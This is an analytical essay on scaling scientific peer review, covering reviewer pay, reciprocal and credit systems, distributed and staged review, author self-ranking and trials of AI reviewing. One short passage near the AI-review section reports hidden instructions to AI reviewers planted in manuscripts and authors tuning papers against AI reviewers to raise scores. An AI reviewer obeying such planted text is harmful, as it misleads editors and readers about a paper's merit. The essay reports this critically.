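A journal that pays for reviews has to pay for the papers it rejects as well. At $250 per review, with two reviews per submission and one acceptance in four:

cost per published paper = ($250 × 2) ÷ 0.25 = $2,000

Vines and Mudditt (2021), in *What's wrong with paying for peer review*, make the same calculation with a $450 fee and 2.2 reviews, and get $3,960. They wrote the piece to argue against payment in a debate, and Mudditt runs PLOS, which would have to pay the fees. Both calculations assume that every submission goes to reviewers. If editors desk-rejected half of the submissions and still accepted a quarter overall, the $2,000 would fall to $1,000.

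On the other hand, $250 is a low fee. For a six-hour review, it is about $42 an hour, well below the $69.25 that Aczel and colleagues used to value American reviewers' time. Paying it for all 21.8 million journal reviews they estimated for 2020 would still have cost about $5.4 billion.

The *Biology Open* payment pilot cost over £50,000, or more than £2,000 per manuscript, including setup. According to the critique on PREreview, a long-running scheme would likely cost between £500 and £1,000 per article.

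Publishers could pay reviewers out of their profits, but Vines and Mudditt expect them to raise prices for authors and libraries instead. They also think that even $100 per review would wipe out the surplus of most scientific societies that publish journals. One reader replied that large publishers could then outbid society journals for the best reviewers.

If a journal adds the cost of paying reviewers to its publication fee, authors of accepted papers pay for the reviews of rejected ones. The journal also loses money on every paper it rejects, which gives it a reason to prefer lenient reviewers. *Biology Open* has shown no sign of this so far. It accepted 59% of the papers with paid reviews and 61% of the others. Charging $500 for every submission would avoid both problems, but that is five times the $100 submission fee that already puts poorer universities at a disadvantage.

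Few publishers have tried to build a business around paying reviewers. Jonas Kunst founded one four years ago to pay reviewers and editors, and called it an "uphill battle" in Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* (2026).

### New hours or borrowed ones

Faster reviews are good for authors, but they don't add reviewing capacity. A four-hour review takes four hours whether the reviewer does it in the first week or the sixth. Payment adds capacity only if it leads people to spend more hours reviewing in total.

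A journal that pays reviewers may just be taking their time from journals that don't. The political scientist Ingo Rohlfing writes in *Will Paying Reviewers Ease the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) that he gives paid requests priority, and may put other reviews on hold or decline unpaid ones. If every journal paid, no request would stand out for being paid, and he doubts that researchers would put all their reviews ahead of their own research and teaching.

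A trial at one journal can't show whether paying reviewers gets them to write more reviews or only draws reviews away from other journals. Suppose the reviewers in a field write 1,000 reviews a year, 100 for each of ten journals, and one journal starts paying and gets 120. If the extra 20 came from the other nine journals, each would lose about two, which nobody would notice, and the paying journal's records would look the same as if reviewers had worked more. But the difference matters a lot if all ten journals start to pay. If payment only moves reviews between journals, the field would still get 1,000 and would now have to pay for them. If reviewers work more, it might get up to 1,200.

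To find out whether incentives at one journal reduce reviewers' work for others, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers across many journals. Chetty and colleagues partly did this by checking how quickly their referees reported to other journals, and found little or no effect on their speed there. This is reassuring, but referees could keep up their speed elsewhere by agreeing to review fewer papers.

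Payment is more likely to add reviewing hours if it attracts people who don't review now. *Paying reviewers and regulating the number of papers* suggests paying retired senior researchers and professional reviewers. That seems more promising than offering a busy professor $250, although retired researchers may not know the newest methods. Bergstrom and Gross warn that payment could also reduce the supply of reviews if people who used to review out of duty decide their time is worth more than the fee. They mention prizes for the best reviews as an alternative.

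### Making authors review

Paying $250 for each of three reviews per paper would have cost NeurIPS about $23 million in 2026. AI conferences rely mostly on reciprocal reviewing instead, which requires people who submit papers to review as well.

The rules differ in how many authors have to serve. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (Zhong, 2026) describes how the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2025 required every author with at least a few papers at recognised venues to be available to review, except in extreme circumstances such as parental leave. ACL Rolling Review, which ran the reviewing, has since let authors request an exemption if they lack the expertise, and now asks for one qualified person to vouch for each paper. ICLR also asks for a qualified author on each submission, but Arbuzov and colleagues point out that one person can cover several papers.

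Reciprocal reviewing has an important advantage over relying on volunteers, which is that the supply of reviews can grow with the number of submissions, including resubmissions. This works only if most papers have an author who qualifies. ICLR needed 3.9 reviews per paper in 2026, and about 20% of papers had no reviewer among their authors. If each of the other papers had supplied one person, and ICLR had relied on them alone:

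reviews per person = 3.9 ÷ 0.80 = 4.9

If half of the papers brought nobody, each person would have to write 7.8.

Conferences enforce the duty to review by rejecting the papers of people who neglect it. In 2025, CVPR rejected 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted because their authors included reviewers who had disappeared or written extremely poor reviews. At ICLR 2026, a paper could be rejected if the reviewer its authors nominated behaved irresponsibly. *Which Coauthor Should I Nominate in My 99 ICLR Submissions?* (2025) analyses how authors can choose nominees to reduce this risk. The safest choice is a co-author who reviews conscientiously, which is partly what the conference wants. ICML 2026 used watermarks to catch reviewers who broke its ban on AI-written reviews. It flagged about 1% of reviews and rejected about 2% of submissions for this.

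These penalties also hurt people who did nothing wrong. A PhD student can lose a year's work because a supervisor didn't send in a review. Conferences therefore need clear proof before they reject anything, and Zhong argues that this lets most bad reviewing go unpunished. For example, a reviewer who writes "needs more experiments" on every paper has still met the requirement to review.

Zhong also calls compulsory reviewing a "slow-acting poison", arguing that people who don't want to review will do as little as they can get away with. This is plausible, but he doesn't measure it, and he accepts that the system would collapse if everyone could opt out freely. Conferences could test the claim with little extra work, because most papers already have several reviewers and organisers could compare what volunteers and required reviewers write about the same papers.

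### Earning the right to submit

Credit systems let people choose when to review. Under Zhong's proposal, a standard review would earn one point and an emergency review two, and conferences would share the point accounts. A reviewer could use five points to get out of an assigned duty or 100 to cover conference registration. Editors could deduct points for reviews that are careless but not bad enough to warrant a desk rejection.

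The price of submitting could depend on demand. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design*, propose updating it every month:

new price = old price + *γ* × (submissions − reviewing capacity)

Here *γ* sets how quickly the price reacts. If *γ* is 0.001 and authors submit 1,000 more papers than reviewers can handle, the price rises from three credits to four. Newcomers would start with some credits, and unused credits would expire. The proposal includes a pilot at a software engineering workshop, but there are no results yet.

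Quorum, an information technology journal that opened in September 2026, already works this way. Reviewers earn one credit for each first review of a paper, and authors spend one credit on each submission. *Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (Ozer, 2026) simulated the journal's first two years, running each scenario 40 times. Ozer, who founded the journal, assumed the simulation's inputs because there was no real data.

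Scholars need a credit to submit a paper to Quorum, and they earn credits by reviewing, so no one can submit until there is a paper to review. The journal therefore gives 20 scholars a free first submission. In the simulation without these free submissions, nobody ever submitted anything, which follows from the rules.

Credits then pile up, because each paper's three reviewers earn one credit each, while its author spends only one. In the main scenario, the 330 members had about 3.7 unspent credits each after two years. Someone with that many credits has little reason to accept another review. Authors can also submit a paper after doing only one review, although the paper needs three, so the journal still depends on other people reviewing more than they have to. Requiring three credits per submission would match the credits spent to those earned, but then the total number of credits would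 never grow, and a few people saving theirs could stop others from submitting. Ozer prefers to cap balances or let credits expire.

The simulation is most useful for small fields. It divides scholars into six specialities and at first invites only people in the paper's own speciality. In the smallest version, the community starts with 25 people and grows to about 60. Each speciality starts with about four people, so an author has only three close colleagues, and all of them would have to agree to review the paper. If each accepts 40% of invitations, the chance that all three agree is 0.4³, or about 6%.

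In the small community, 49% of papers still lacked three reviewers after 60 days when the journal kept looking only within the speciality. That share fell to 5% when the journal invited people from two neighbouring specialities after a week and asked for volunteers. The journal also published about 83 papers instead of 25.

The simulation probably makes small fields look better off than they are, because its reviewers from neighbouring specialities judge papers as accurately as the specialists do and nobody has a conflict of interest. In a real field of 60 people, many potential reviewers would be the author's collaborators. It also can't show whether credits make people review more, because its scholars accept invitations at the same rate whether they have no credits or ten.

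## Sharing the work: distributed review and review in stages

Conferences that require authors to review still need them to be qualified, and many authors aren't. Distributed review has no such requirement. Everyone who applies in a round reviews some of the other applications, so each new application adds a reviewer.

The idea comes from astronomy, where researchers compete for time on telescopes. The astronomer Michael Merrifield had three weeks to assess 113 proposals for the European Southern Observatory (ESO). At 20 minutes each, that is about 38 hours of work before the panel even meets. Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope time without tears*, proposed giving the job to the applicants instead:

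1. Each applicant receives a set of other people's proposals from the same subfield and ranks them in the order they think the community would choose. Anyone who misses the deadline loses their own proposal.
2. The organisers combine the rankings. In a set of eight, the top proposal gets seven points, the next gets six, and the last gets none. Each proposal's total decides its place on the overall list.
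3. The organisers compare each applicant's ranking with the overall list. Applicants who matched it closely move up a few places themselves.

Suppose 100 applicants each rank eight proposals, so that each proposal gets eight opinions. If 200 people apply, both numbers stay at eight. On a panel where everyone reads everything, each member's load would double from 100 proposals to 200.

### Self-interest and conformity

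Applicants have an obvious reason to rank strong rivals low, and Merrifield and Saari added the bonus for agreement partly to discourage this. For a set of four proposals, their measure of agreement is:

agreement = 1 − (total difference in ranks ÷ 8)

Suppose the group's order is A, B, C, D, and D is a risky project that most people put last.

| An applicant's ranking | Reason | Total difference | Agreement |
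|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | Predicts the group correctly | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, D, A | Wants to hurt A, a strong rival | 6 | 0.25 |
| D, A, B, C | Honestly thinks D is the best | 6 | 0.25 |

Merrifield and Saari suggest moving applicants who score above 0.6 up the list and those who score below 0.3 down. The saboteur and the honest dissenter would both move down, so an applicant who wants the bonus should rank D last, whatever she thinks of it.

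Merrifield and Saari say a drift towards "conservative mediocrity" may be the greatest concern about their scheme. They suggest telling all applicants to support exciting long shots, so that everyone expects the others to do the same. Another option is to split applicants into groups and let each person rank only proposals from outside their own group. This can remove the reason to harm rivals without rewarding agreement, although Arbuzov and colleagues note that it makes selection somewhat worse.

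### Ten proposals each at ALMA

ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, runs the largest distributed review system in astronomy. It switched most proposals to this system in 2021. Each team names a member, who can be a student, to rank and comment on ten proposals, and ALMA rejects the team's own proposal if that person doesn't finish. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compares five cycles of this system, covering 8,086 proposals, with eight earlier cycles of panel review.

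The total number of reviews went up. In 2019, the last year before the switch, 158 panel members wrote 10,702 reviews, or about 68 each. In 2025, 1,106 people wrote 15,931, or about 14 each, even though there were slightly fewer proposals. Total hours may still have fallen, because panel members also had to travel and attend meetings. The clearest gain is that each person has far fewer proposals to read.

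Individual reviewers agreed very little. About a quarter of proposals received both the best and the worst possible rank from different reviewers. Two reviewers who ranked the same pair of proposals put them in the same order 56–57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Panel members agreed no more often before they met. After discussion they agreed 63–71% of the time, though some of this agreement may come from panel members influencing one another.

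If opinions follow a bell curve, agreement of 56–57% corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.2 for one reviewer. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of ten reviewers then has a reliability of about 0.7. ALMA seems to get fairly repeatable rankings from very noisy reviewers by using many of them.

In 2025, 228 reviewers rated other people's comments without seeing the ranks or the writers' names. They rated students' comments about as highly as senior researchers'. Overall, they called 54% of the comments high quality, 36% adequate and 10% low quality. At that rate, about 65% of applicants would get at least one low-quality review among their ten.

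ALMA also began hiding applicants' identities from reviewers when it introduced distributed review, so this comparison can't fully separate the effects of the two changes. For example, the most experienced applicants lost some of their advantage, but anonymity is the more likely cause. The loss began in 2019, when panels still reviewed the proposals but ALMA had already stopped showing who led each one.

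ALMA's results may not carry over to papers. A telescope proposal is a short plan, while a paper can contain long proofs or dozens of experiments. At two hours per review, ten full reviews of a conference paper would take 20 hours, compared with six hours for three reviews. Most journals also receive papers throughout the year, so they have no fixed round of applicants to share the work.

### Trials by research funders

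The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, had both applicants and a panel judge the same 140 proposals. According to *Applicants as reviewers*, 323 applicants reviewed four or five proposals each, which gave each proposal roughly ten reviews. The applicants' scores produced a list of ten proposals and the panel chose eleven. Only three proposals were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance.

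The low overlap doesn't show which list was better, but the applicants' choices weren't very stable. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the reviews, an average of only 5.5 of the ten winners stayed on the list. Panels have similar problems. In an ESO trial that Arbuzov and colleagues describe, agreement about the top quarter of proposals was about 40% for both applicants and panels.

Distributed review was faster. It took six weeks at the Volkswagen Foundation, compared with 13 to 14 for the panel, according to Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding* (2025). A trial at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's largest public research funder, reached decisions 53–65% faster than usual, according to the UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)*. Extra reviewers in that trial improved reliability about as much as expected. The intraclass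 correlation rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, close to the 0.67 that the Spearman–Brown formula predicts.

UKRI plans to use distributed review more widely, according to RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes*. The method gives applicants extra credit if their reviews resemble other people's. In *Experimenting with Grant Peer Review*, van den Besselaar and Mom (2026) object that this encourages conservative reviewing. They add that some applicants may apply elsewhere because they don't want rivals to see their ideas.

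Van den Besselaar and Mom studied another way to share the work, a new review format at Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation. The foundation's usual process had left 100 of 235 applications with one review instead of the required two. In the new format, about seven people discuss about eleven applications online, and each comments on the parts they understand, which may be only the statistics. This seems to save time and let more people take part, but the reviewers see one another's comments, so their opinions are no longer independent.

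### Full reviews for finalists only

In November 2026, Arbuzov and colleagues proposed adapting distributed review to conference papers by having authors rank short summaries. For 1,000 submissions, their design works like this:

1. An AI system checks each paper for clear writing and basic errors of reasoning, and turns back 200. This step is optional.
2. The AI drafts a summary of each remaining paper, covering the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence offered. The authors correct and approve it.
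3. Each submission supplies one of its authors as a reader. Readers sort summaries in sets of ten, spending about six minutes on each, until 20 people have ranked every paper.
4. The top 300 papers get three full reviews each, also from these readers, who check whether the evidence supports the claims. The conference accepts 245, using both the summary rankings and the full reviews.

A set of ten takes an hour to sort and a full review takes two:

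sorting: 800 × 20 ÷ 10 × 1 hour = 1,600 hours

full reviews: 300 × 3 × 2 hours = 1,800 hours

total: 3,400 hours

today: 1,000 × 3 × 2 hours = 6,000 hours

The total leaves out the half hour that authors spend on each summary, which adds at least 400 hours. Without the AI check, readers would sort all 1,000 summaries, and the total would be 3,800 hours. The saving also depends on quick sorting. If sorting took 12 minutes per summary, the design would take 5,000 hours. The saving would be larger if a full review took three hours instead of two, with the design taking 4,300 hours against 9,000.

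Arbuzov and colleagues had no data on how well people judge summaries, so they tested what would happen if their assumptions were wrong. The table shows how often the conference accepts papers whose true rank is between the top 3% and the top 10%.

| Assumption | What they changed | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | – | 95.5% |
| A summary tells a reader as much as a full paper tells a reviewer | Summary rankings are three times as noisy | 85.8% |
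| Any author judges as well as today's reviewers | All readers are six times as noisy | 74.2% |
| The AI check is as accurate as one full review | The check is eight times as noisy | 87.6% |
| Readers make independent errors | Readers share some of their errors | 81.5% |
| Today's system, for comparison | – | 74% |

The design does at least as well as today's system in every row. Shared errors are probably the biggest worry, because 20 people who read the same AI-drafted summary may all get the same wrong impression. The simulation also leaves out cheating. Authors could rank rivals low or exaggerate their own results in the summary, although the full reviews should catch some of the exaggeration.

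Authors would also lose feedback. Of every 1,000 papers, 700 would get no written review from a person. All 700 would get the AI's report, and 500 would also get their average place in the sets of ten. An author who is told that a paper came sixth on average doesn't know what to fix, and may just send it elsewhere.

A milder version has already worked at the AI conference AAAI, which in 2021 gave each of 7,133 papers two reviews and rejected 2,615 of them at that point. The rest got at least four reviews in total. If they got exactly four, the conference needed about 23,300 reviews, 18% fewer than if every paper had got four. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an estimate that only 2.9% of the papers rejected early would eventually have been accepted.

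Savings in reviewers' work can be hard to confirm, though. In 2012, two divisions of the US National Science Foundation started asking for four-page preliminary proposals and inviting only the best applicants to write full ones. Reviewers' workload fell by 26% in one division and 18% in the other, but it also fell by 24% in programmes used for comparison.

### Reviews that travel with a paper

If a paper goes to three journals and each gets an average of 2.5 new reviews, the total is 7.5 reviews. If the original reviews travel with the paper and each later journal asks for only one more, the total falls to 4.5. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a simulation in which journals that shared reviews did at least as well as the usual system, with far less reviewer time.

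Sharing reviews also keeps known errors on record when a paper is resubmitted, but it does the same for reviews that were harsh by chance. An author who happened to get three unusually harsh reviewers has good reason to want a fresh start, so a voluntary scheme would probably attract mostly papers with good reviews.

The biology journal eLife publishes reviews alongside papers. Since 2023 it has published the papers it sends to reviewers, without making a final decision to accept or reject them. Readers can see which claims the reviewers doubted, and authors don't need another round of review elsewhere to get the paper published. This doesn't make the original reviews any quicker, and it saves time later only if authors, employers and other journals are willing to rely on those reviews. Editors still have to choose which papers to send to reviewers.

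### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Authors know things about their papers that reviewers don't, but they have a reason to exaggerate. Su (2022), in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, avoids part of this problem by asking authors only to rank their own submissions. His "isotonic mechanism" then changes the reviewers' scores as little as possible to fit that ranking.

Suppose an author's four papers have average scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, but she thinks the third is better than the second. If *y* is a paper's original score and *r* is its adjusted score, the mechanism minimises the sum of (*r* − *y*)² while requiring:

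*r*₁ ≥ *r*₃ ≥ *r*₂ ≥ *r*₄

The second and third papers both get the average of 7 and 4, so the new scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, tested this on 2,592 papers that 1,342 authors had ranked. They adjusted one reviewer's score for each paper and compared it with the average of the other reviewers' scores. The adjustment reduced the squared error by 19–23%. The gain would probably be smaller for an average of three or four scores, which has less noise to remove. The test shows that adjusted scores better predict other reviewers' scores, but not that they better identify correct papers.

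The authors in this experiment knew that their rankings wouldn't affect any decisions. Su proved that authors do best by ranking their papers honestly under certain conditions, but those conditions can fail. Suppose a conference accepts papers that score at least 6, and an author has papers with scores of 8 and 5. If she falsely ranks the weaker one first, both scores become 6.5 and both papers are accepted instead of one. A professor might also favour a paper by a student who needs a job.

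ICML 2026 therefore used the rankings more cautiously. As Su and Su explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, area chairs learned when the adjusted and original scores were far apart, but not which was higher. They could then reread the reviews or recruit an extra reviewer. In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment under way at the conference to measure how the number of papers an author ranks affects the results. The mechanism can't help a paper if none of its authors submitted another one, but 77% of papers at ICML 2023 had at least one author with several submissions.

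### Letting AI review the simpler studies

In December 2026, the public health researchers Jay Maddock and Meg Patterson suggested splitting journal papers into two tiers. In an interview for Texas A&M University's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026), they explained that AI would review simpler studies, such as one-off surveys and systematic reviews of earlier research. Journals would label these papers as AI-reviewed or publish them in a companion journal. People would review more complex work, such as experiments, and recheck a random sample of the AI-reviewed papers.

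If 40% of a journal's submissions were in the simpler tier and people rechecked 5% of those, human reviewing would fall by 38%. But errors in papers with simple designs can still do harm. Doctors use systematic reviews to choose treatments, for example. It might be better to assign human reviewers according to how much damage a mistake could do.

### Hours, decisions and soundness

| Approach | Reviewing hours | Decisions | Soundness |
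|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed review | Spread over more people | Similar to panel members' views before discussion | Rankings alone don't check it |
| Staged review | 43% fewer in a simulation | Better in a simulation | Full reviews check finalists |
| Shared or published reviews | Fewer if others reuse them | Depends on the original reviewers | Known errors stay visible |
| Authors' rankings | No direct saving | Scores predict other reviewers' views better | No check |
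| Two tiers | Fewer for simpler studies | Untested | Depends on the AI |

Most of these schemes make it easier to choose between papers but do little to find errors in them. Merrifield and Saari acknowledge that reviewers cannot use a ranking to point out that a proposed study has already been done. They suggest asking experts to check the winning proposals for such problems.

The staged design would give each finalist three full reviews, the same number as now, so reviewers would probably miss about as many errors in the accepted papers. But it would save 2,600 hours per 1,000 submissions. The American Economic Association's lab seems to need 18 to 24 hours per paper, so the time saved would be enough to rerun the analysis in 108 to 144 of the 300 finalists.

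## How far human review could scale if AI multiplied research output

In a simulation, staged review saves 43% of reviewing hours, enough to review 76% more papers. AI could increase output by much more. Craven (2026), in *Where will all the papers go?*, imagines a mathematician who writes every line of a proof herself, uses AI only to search the literature, test her intermediate steps and speed up a program, and finishes in half the time. If everyone worked like her and used the time saved to write more, output would double without AI writing any of the papers.

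### Hours per researcher

Reviewing for journals took over 100 million hours in 2020, by the estimate of Aczel and colleagues. UNESCO's count of researchers worldwide is 8,854,288, according to *Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers*. If they all shared the work equally:

100 million ÷ 8.85 million = 11.3 hours each per year

Reviewing ten times as many papers would take each reviewer 113 hours a year, or about three weeks of full-time work. Reviewing a hundred times as many would take 1,129 hours, which is 64% of a 1,767-hour working year.

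Researchers don't share the work equally, however. Suppose a fifth of them do four-fifths of it. Each person in that group then does four times the average:

| Who does the reviewing | Hours each now | With 10 times the papers | With 100 times the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers equally | 11 | 113 | 1,129 |
| The busiest fifth, doing four-fifths of it | 45 | 452 | 4,518 |
| University staff only, equally | 52 | 522 | 5,224 |

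If the number of papers grew a hundredfold, the busiest fifth would each have to do more than two and a half years of full-time reviewing every year. If nobody reviewed for more than one day a week, the system could handle 31 times as many papers with the work shared equally, but only about eight times as many with it concentrated like this.

The last row of the table uses a narrower count of 1,914,149 university staff, from the same source as the UNESCO figure. This row is probably closest to a typical academic's experience. *The political economy of academic publishing* surveyed Austrian social scientists and found that they did an average of 7.55 reviews a year at 7.35 hours each, or about 55 hours. They had received an average of 16.7 requests, so accepting every one would have meant only 2.2 times as many reviews.

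The number of researchers is uncertain too. UNESCO counts full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on research count as one. Ayan, Haak and Ginther (2023), in *How many people in the world do research and development?*, think its figures are too low. They extrapolate from American surveys to estimate that 35 million people work in research and development, though they admit this takes "heroic assumptions". A larger count wouldn't add many reviewers, because about 71% of the Americans whose main work is research and development are in business, and 59% have no degree above a bachelor's.

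Training more researchers would increase review capacity slowly. The number of researchers grew by 13.7% between 2014 and 2018, according to UN News' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science*. At that rate, it would take about 72 years to grow tenfold. Submissions would take less than 13 years if they kept growing by 20% a year, as Elsevier's did in 2025.

### Harder papers and easier batches

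These figures assume that an average paper takes as long to review as it does now. If AI-assisted papers took twice as long to review, because they were longer or used less familiar methods, reviewing ten times as many papers would take each researcher 226 hours instead of 113.

Mathematics shows how much worse it could get. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Checking a dense proof line by line can take a reviewer days, according to *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*. If each manuscript needed two referees for three eight-hour days:

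722 × 2 × 24 = 34,656 hours

That is almost 20 years of work for one mathematician. Computers can take over the line-by-line checking when a proof is written in a formal language. But DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a theorem becomes shared knowledge only after mathematicians have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that a huge number of manuscripts will exhaust the attention this takes. Formal checking therefore saves only part of the human work, even when it shows that a proof is correct.

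Some extra papers would be quicker to review than today's. Suppose they come in batches of ten that apply the same method to different data. The first takes the normal time, and each of the others takes a quarter of it:

(1 + 9 × 0.25) ÷ 10 = 0.325 of the normal time per paper

Reviewing ten times as many papers would then take only 3.25 times as many hours, or 37 hours per researcher. A mistake in the shared method would affect all ten papers, so the first review would deserve more time than usual.

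### The limit on overall speed

Checking can also limit how fast research moves. Suppose people's checking takes a share *s* of a project's time and can't go any faster, while AI makes everything else *k* times faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

If human checking takes a share *s* of a project's time and AI makes the rest *k* times faster, the overall speed-up approaches 1/*s* as *k* grows. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a project takes 100 days and 10 of them are human checking, making the rest ten times faster cuts the total to 19 days, a speed-up of 5.3. Making the rest a hundred times faster gives a speed-up of 9.2, and the limit is 10 however fast the AI is.

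It isn't clear what *s* is for science as a whole. Reviewing takes up only 0.6% of researchers' working hours, which would allow a speed-up of about 156, at which point they would do nothing but review. But a project can wait far longer for reviews than reviewers take to write them. If a study takes a year and then waits five weeks for its first reports, and nobody builds on it until they arrive, *s* is 5/57 and the speed-up is limited to about 11. Editors could shorten much of that wait without anyone reading faster.

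Authors' own checking counts as well. Achim cites a survey of scientists who said AI saved them time. Of these, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking the AI's output. The limit applies only if people wait for the checks. Researchers who build on unchecked results can go faster, but they may have to redo a lot of work if one turns out to be wrong.

Several publications identify checking as the main constraint on AI-accelerated science. Wang and colleagues reach this conclusion after reviewing 230 publications and institutional records. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* predicts that the tools people use to write papers will also have to evaluate them. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) argues that keeping AI out of reviewing guarantees collapse, because the number of claims keeps growing while human capacity stays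 fixed. This conclusion follows from its assumptions, but venues can also limit how many papers they review, and some have started to. The equilibrium models of Achim and Kuhle reach more conditional conclusions. In Kuhle's model, the problem reverses if checking becomes easier faster than writing does. In Achim's, making research easier can reduce verified knowledge only if editors can't see quality directly.

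### What AI assistance adds

The AI conference AAAI has run the largest trial of AI reviewing so far. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting got one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that the system wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day for under $1 each. By comparison, three hours of an American reviewer's time would be worth about $208.

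Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead in spotting technical errors. They also thought the AI made more technical errors itself and gave too much weight to minor issues. Among reviewers and chairs, 46.6% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented. The AI didn't replace any human reviewers, so the trial added scrutiny but didn't save reviewers any time.

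In the strongest result in favour of AI, King and Worthington found in October 2026 that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they constructed. They used 124 papers from a service that gives university faculty feedback before they submit to a journal. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper, and GPT-5.5, a model from another company, compared the reviews with their sources hidden. AI judges may be biased towards AI writing, so King and Worthington also tested human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. They asked former journal editors to judge a sample, and the editors preferred the AI reviews too.

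King and Worthington didn't measure whether the AI's advice led to better papers, or what would happen if all journals switched. They also cite an experiment on 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Still, it is now hard to argue that a typical human review is better than the best AI review.

Letting reviewers use AI seems to change much less. ICML randomly assigned some of its 2026 papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text but not for judging the work. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found almost no effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or decisions, with 27.0% of papers accepted under the ban and 26.5% without it. Reviews were 5.5–7% longer when AI was allowed, and area chairs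 rated them very slightly better.

In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model anyway, compared with 91.5% who used one under the looser policy. More may have broken the ban, since detection software classed only 52% of the reviews written under it as human-written, though such software also flags text that AI has merely polished. The two groups therefore differed less in AI use than the policies intended, but the effects were so close to zero that this probably didn't hide a large one. Reviewers who used AI said it saved them time, and these self-reports are the main evidence that it adds capacity.

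AI can also save reviewers work by catching mistakes before submission. ICLR (2026) reports on a Google tool that gave ICML authors private feedback. Among survey respondents with theoretical results, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix. ICLR warns that the tool can flag correct statements and miss real flaws.

*AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that an AI check found major errors in 5.95% of 656 mathematics papers on arXiv from before August 2026 and 1.46% of 137 from August and September. The second figure is only two papers, but a drop this large is unlikely to be chance. Many mathematicians now run drafts through AI before posting them, so the drop may partly reflect authors removing the errors that AI can detect. Other errors could be as common as before.

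AI reviewers can also be too generous. Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 papers from a 2017 language-processing conference that had accepted under 25% of its submissions. Four models accepted nearly all the papers, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. Verma hadn't told them how selective to be, and newer models may be stricter. A conference could correct for leniency by accepting only the highest-scoring papers.

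Manipulation of AI reviewers is harder to correct. Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which AI reviewers' judgements changed although the paper's scientific evidence hadn't improved. People have also found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in public manuscripts. An author can test a paper on an AI reviewer repeatedly and keep the changes that raise its score, which no author can do with a human panel.

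### Why five AI reviewers can count as two

At under $1 a review, a journal could easily buy five AI reviews of every paper. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two reviewers' errors, the average of *n* scores is as reliable as that of this many independent reviewers:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

With *ρ* at 0.5, five reviewers count as 1.7, and even a thousand count as slightly less than two.

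AI reviewers repeat one another's criticisms more often than human reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. When the researchers paired criticisms from two different AI reviewers, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for two humans. Each AI reviewer could list at most five criticisms, which may have pushed them towards the same obvious ones.

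A single AI reviewer made 27% of the criticisms that a human reviewer had made. If three AI reviewers had been independent, they would have covered 61% between them:

1 − 0.73³ = 0.61

They actually covered 46%. The shortfall may be partly because some criticisms are hard for anyone to think of. The study tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Better models now exist, but they could still miss the same criticisms as each other.

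One AI reviewer on a human panel is much more useful than readers might infer from these figures. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human had raised, and 82% of those were correct. Replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI would barely reduce the range of criticisms, but replacing all three would lose about half of the specific points the humans made.

Using different models catches more errors than running one model repeatedly. In Litvak's planted-error experiment, running the same model three times found no extra errors, but pooling all the systems' findings raised the number caught from 71 to 93 out of 100. As *Managing Verification Debt* points out, repeated agreement between models isn't independent evidence.

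Shared errors can mislead a whole field. In Kuhle's model, careful papers are each independently right 80% of the time, while papers that copy an AI's answer are all right or all wrong together. When the AI is wrong, most papers on the question will be wrong if more than 37.5% of them copy it. If an AI referee also rejects half of the papers that disagree with it, the threshold drops to about 17%.

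### Three ways to divide the checking

Suppose output grows tenfold. The table compares reviewing everything as now with two ways to keep the total at today's 100 million hours:

| | Review everything as now | Review only what others rely on | Machine checks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | 1 billion | 100 million, if that is a tenth of papers | 100 million, if machines do nine-tenths of the work |
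| Left unverified | Most data and code, and many errors in the text | Almost everything in the other papers | Whether the data are real, and errors that machines share |
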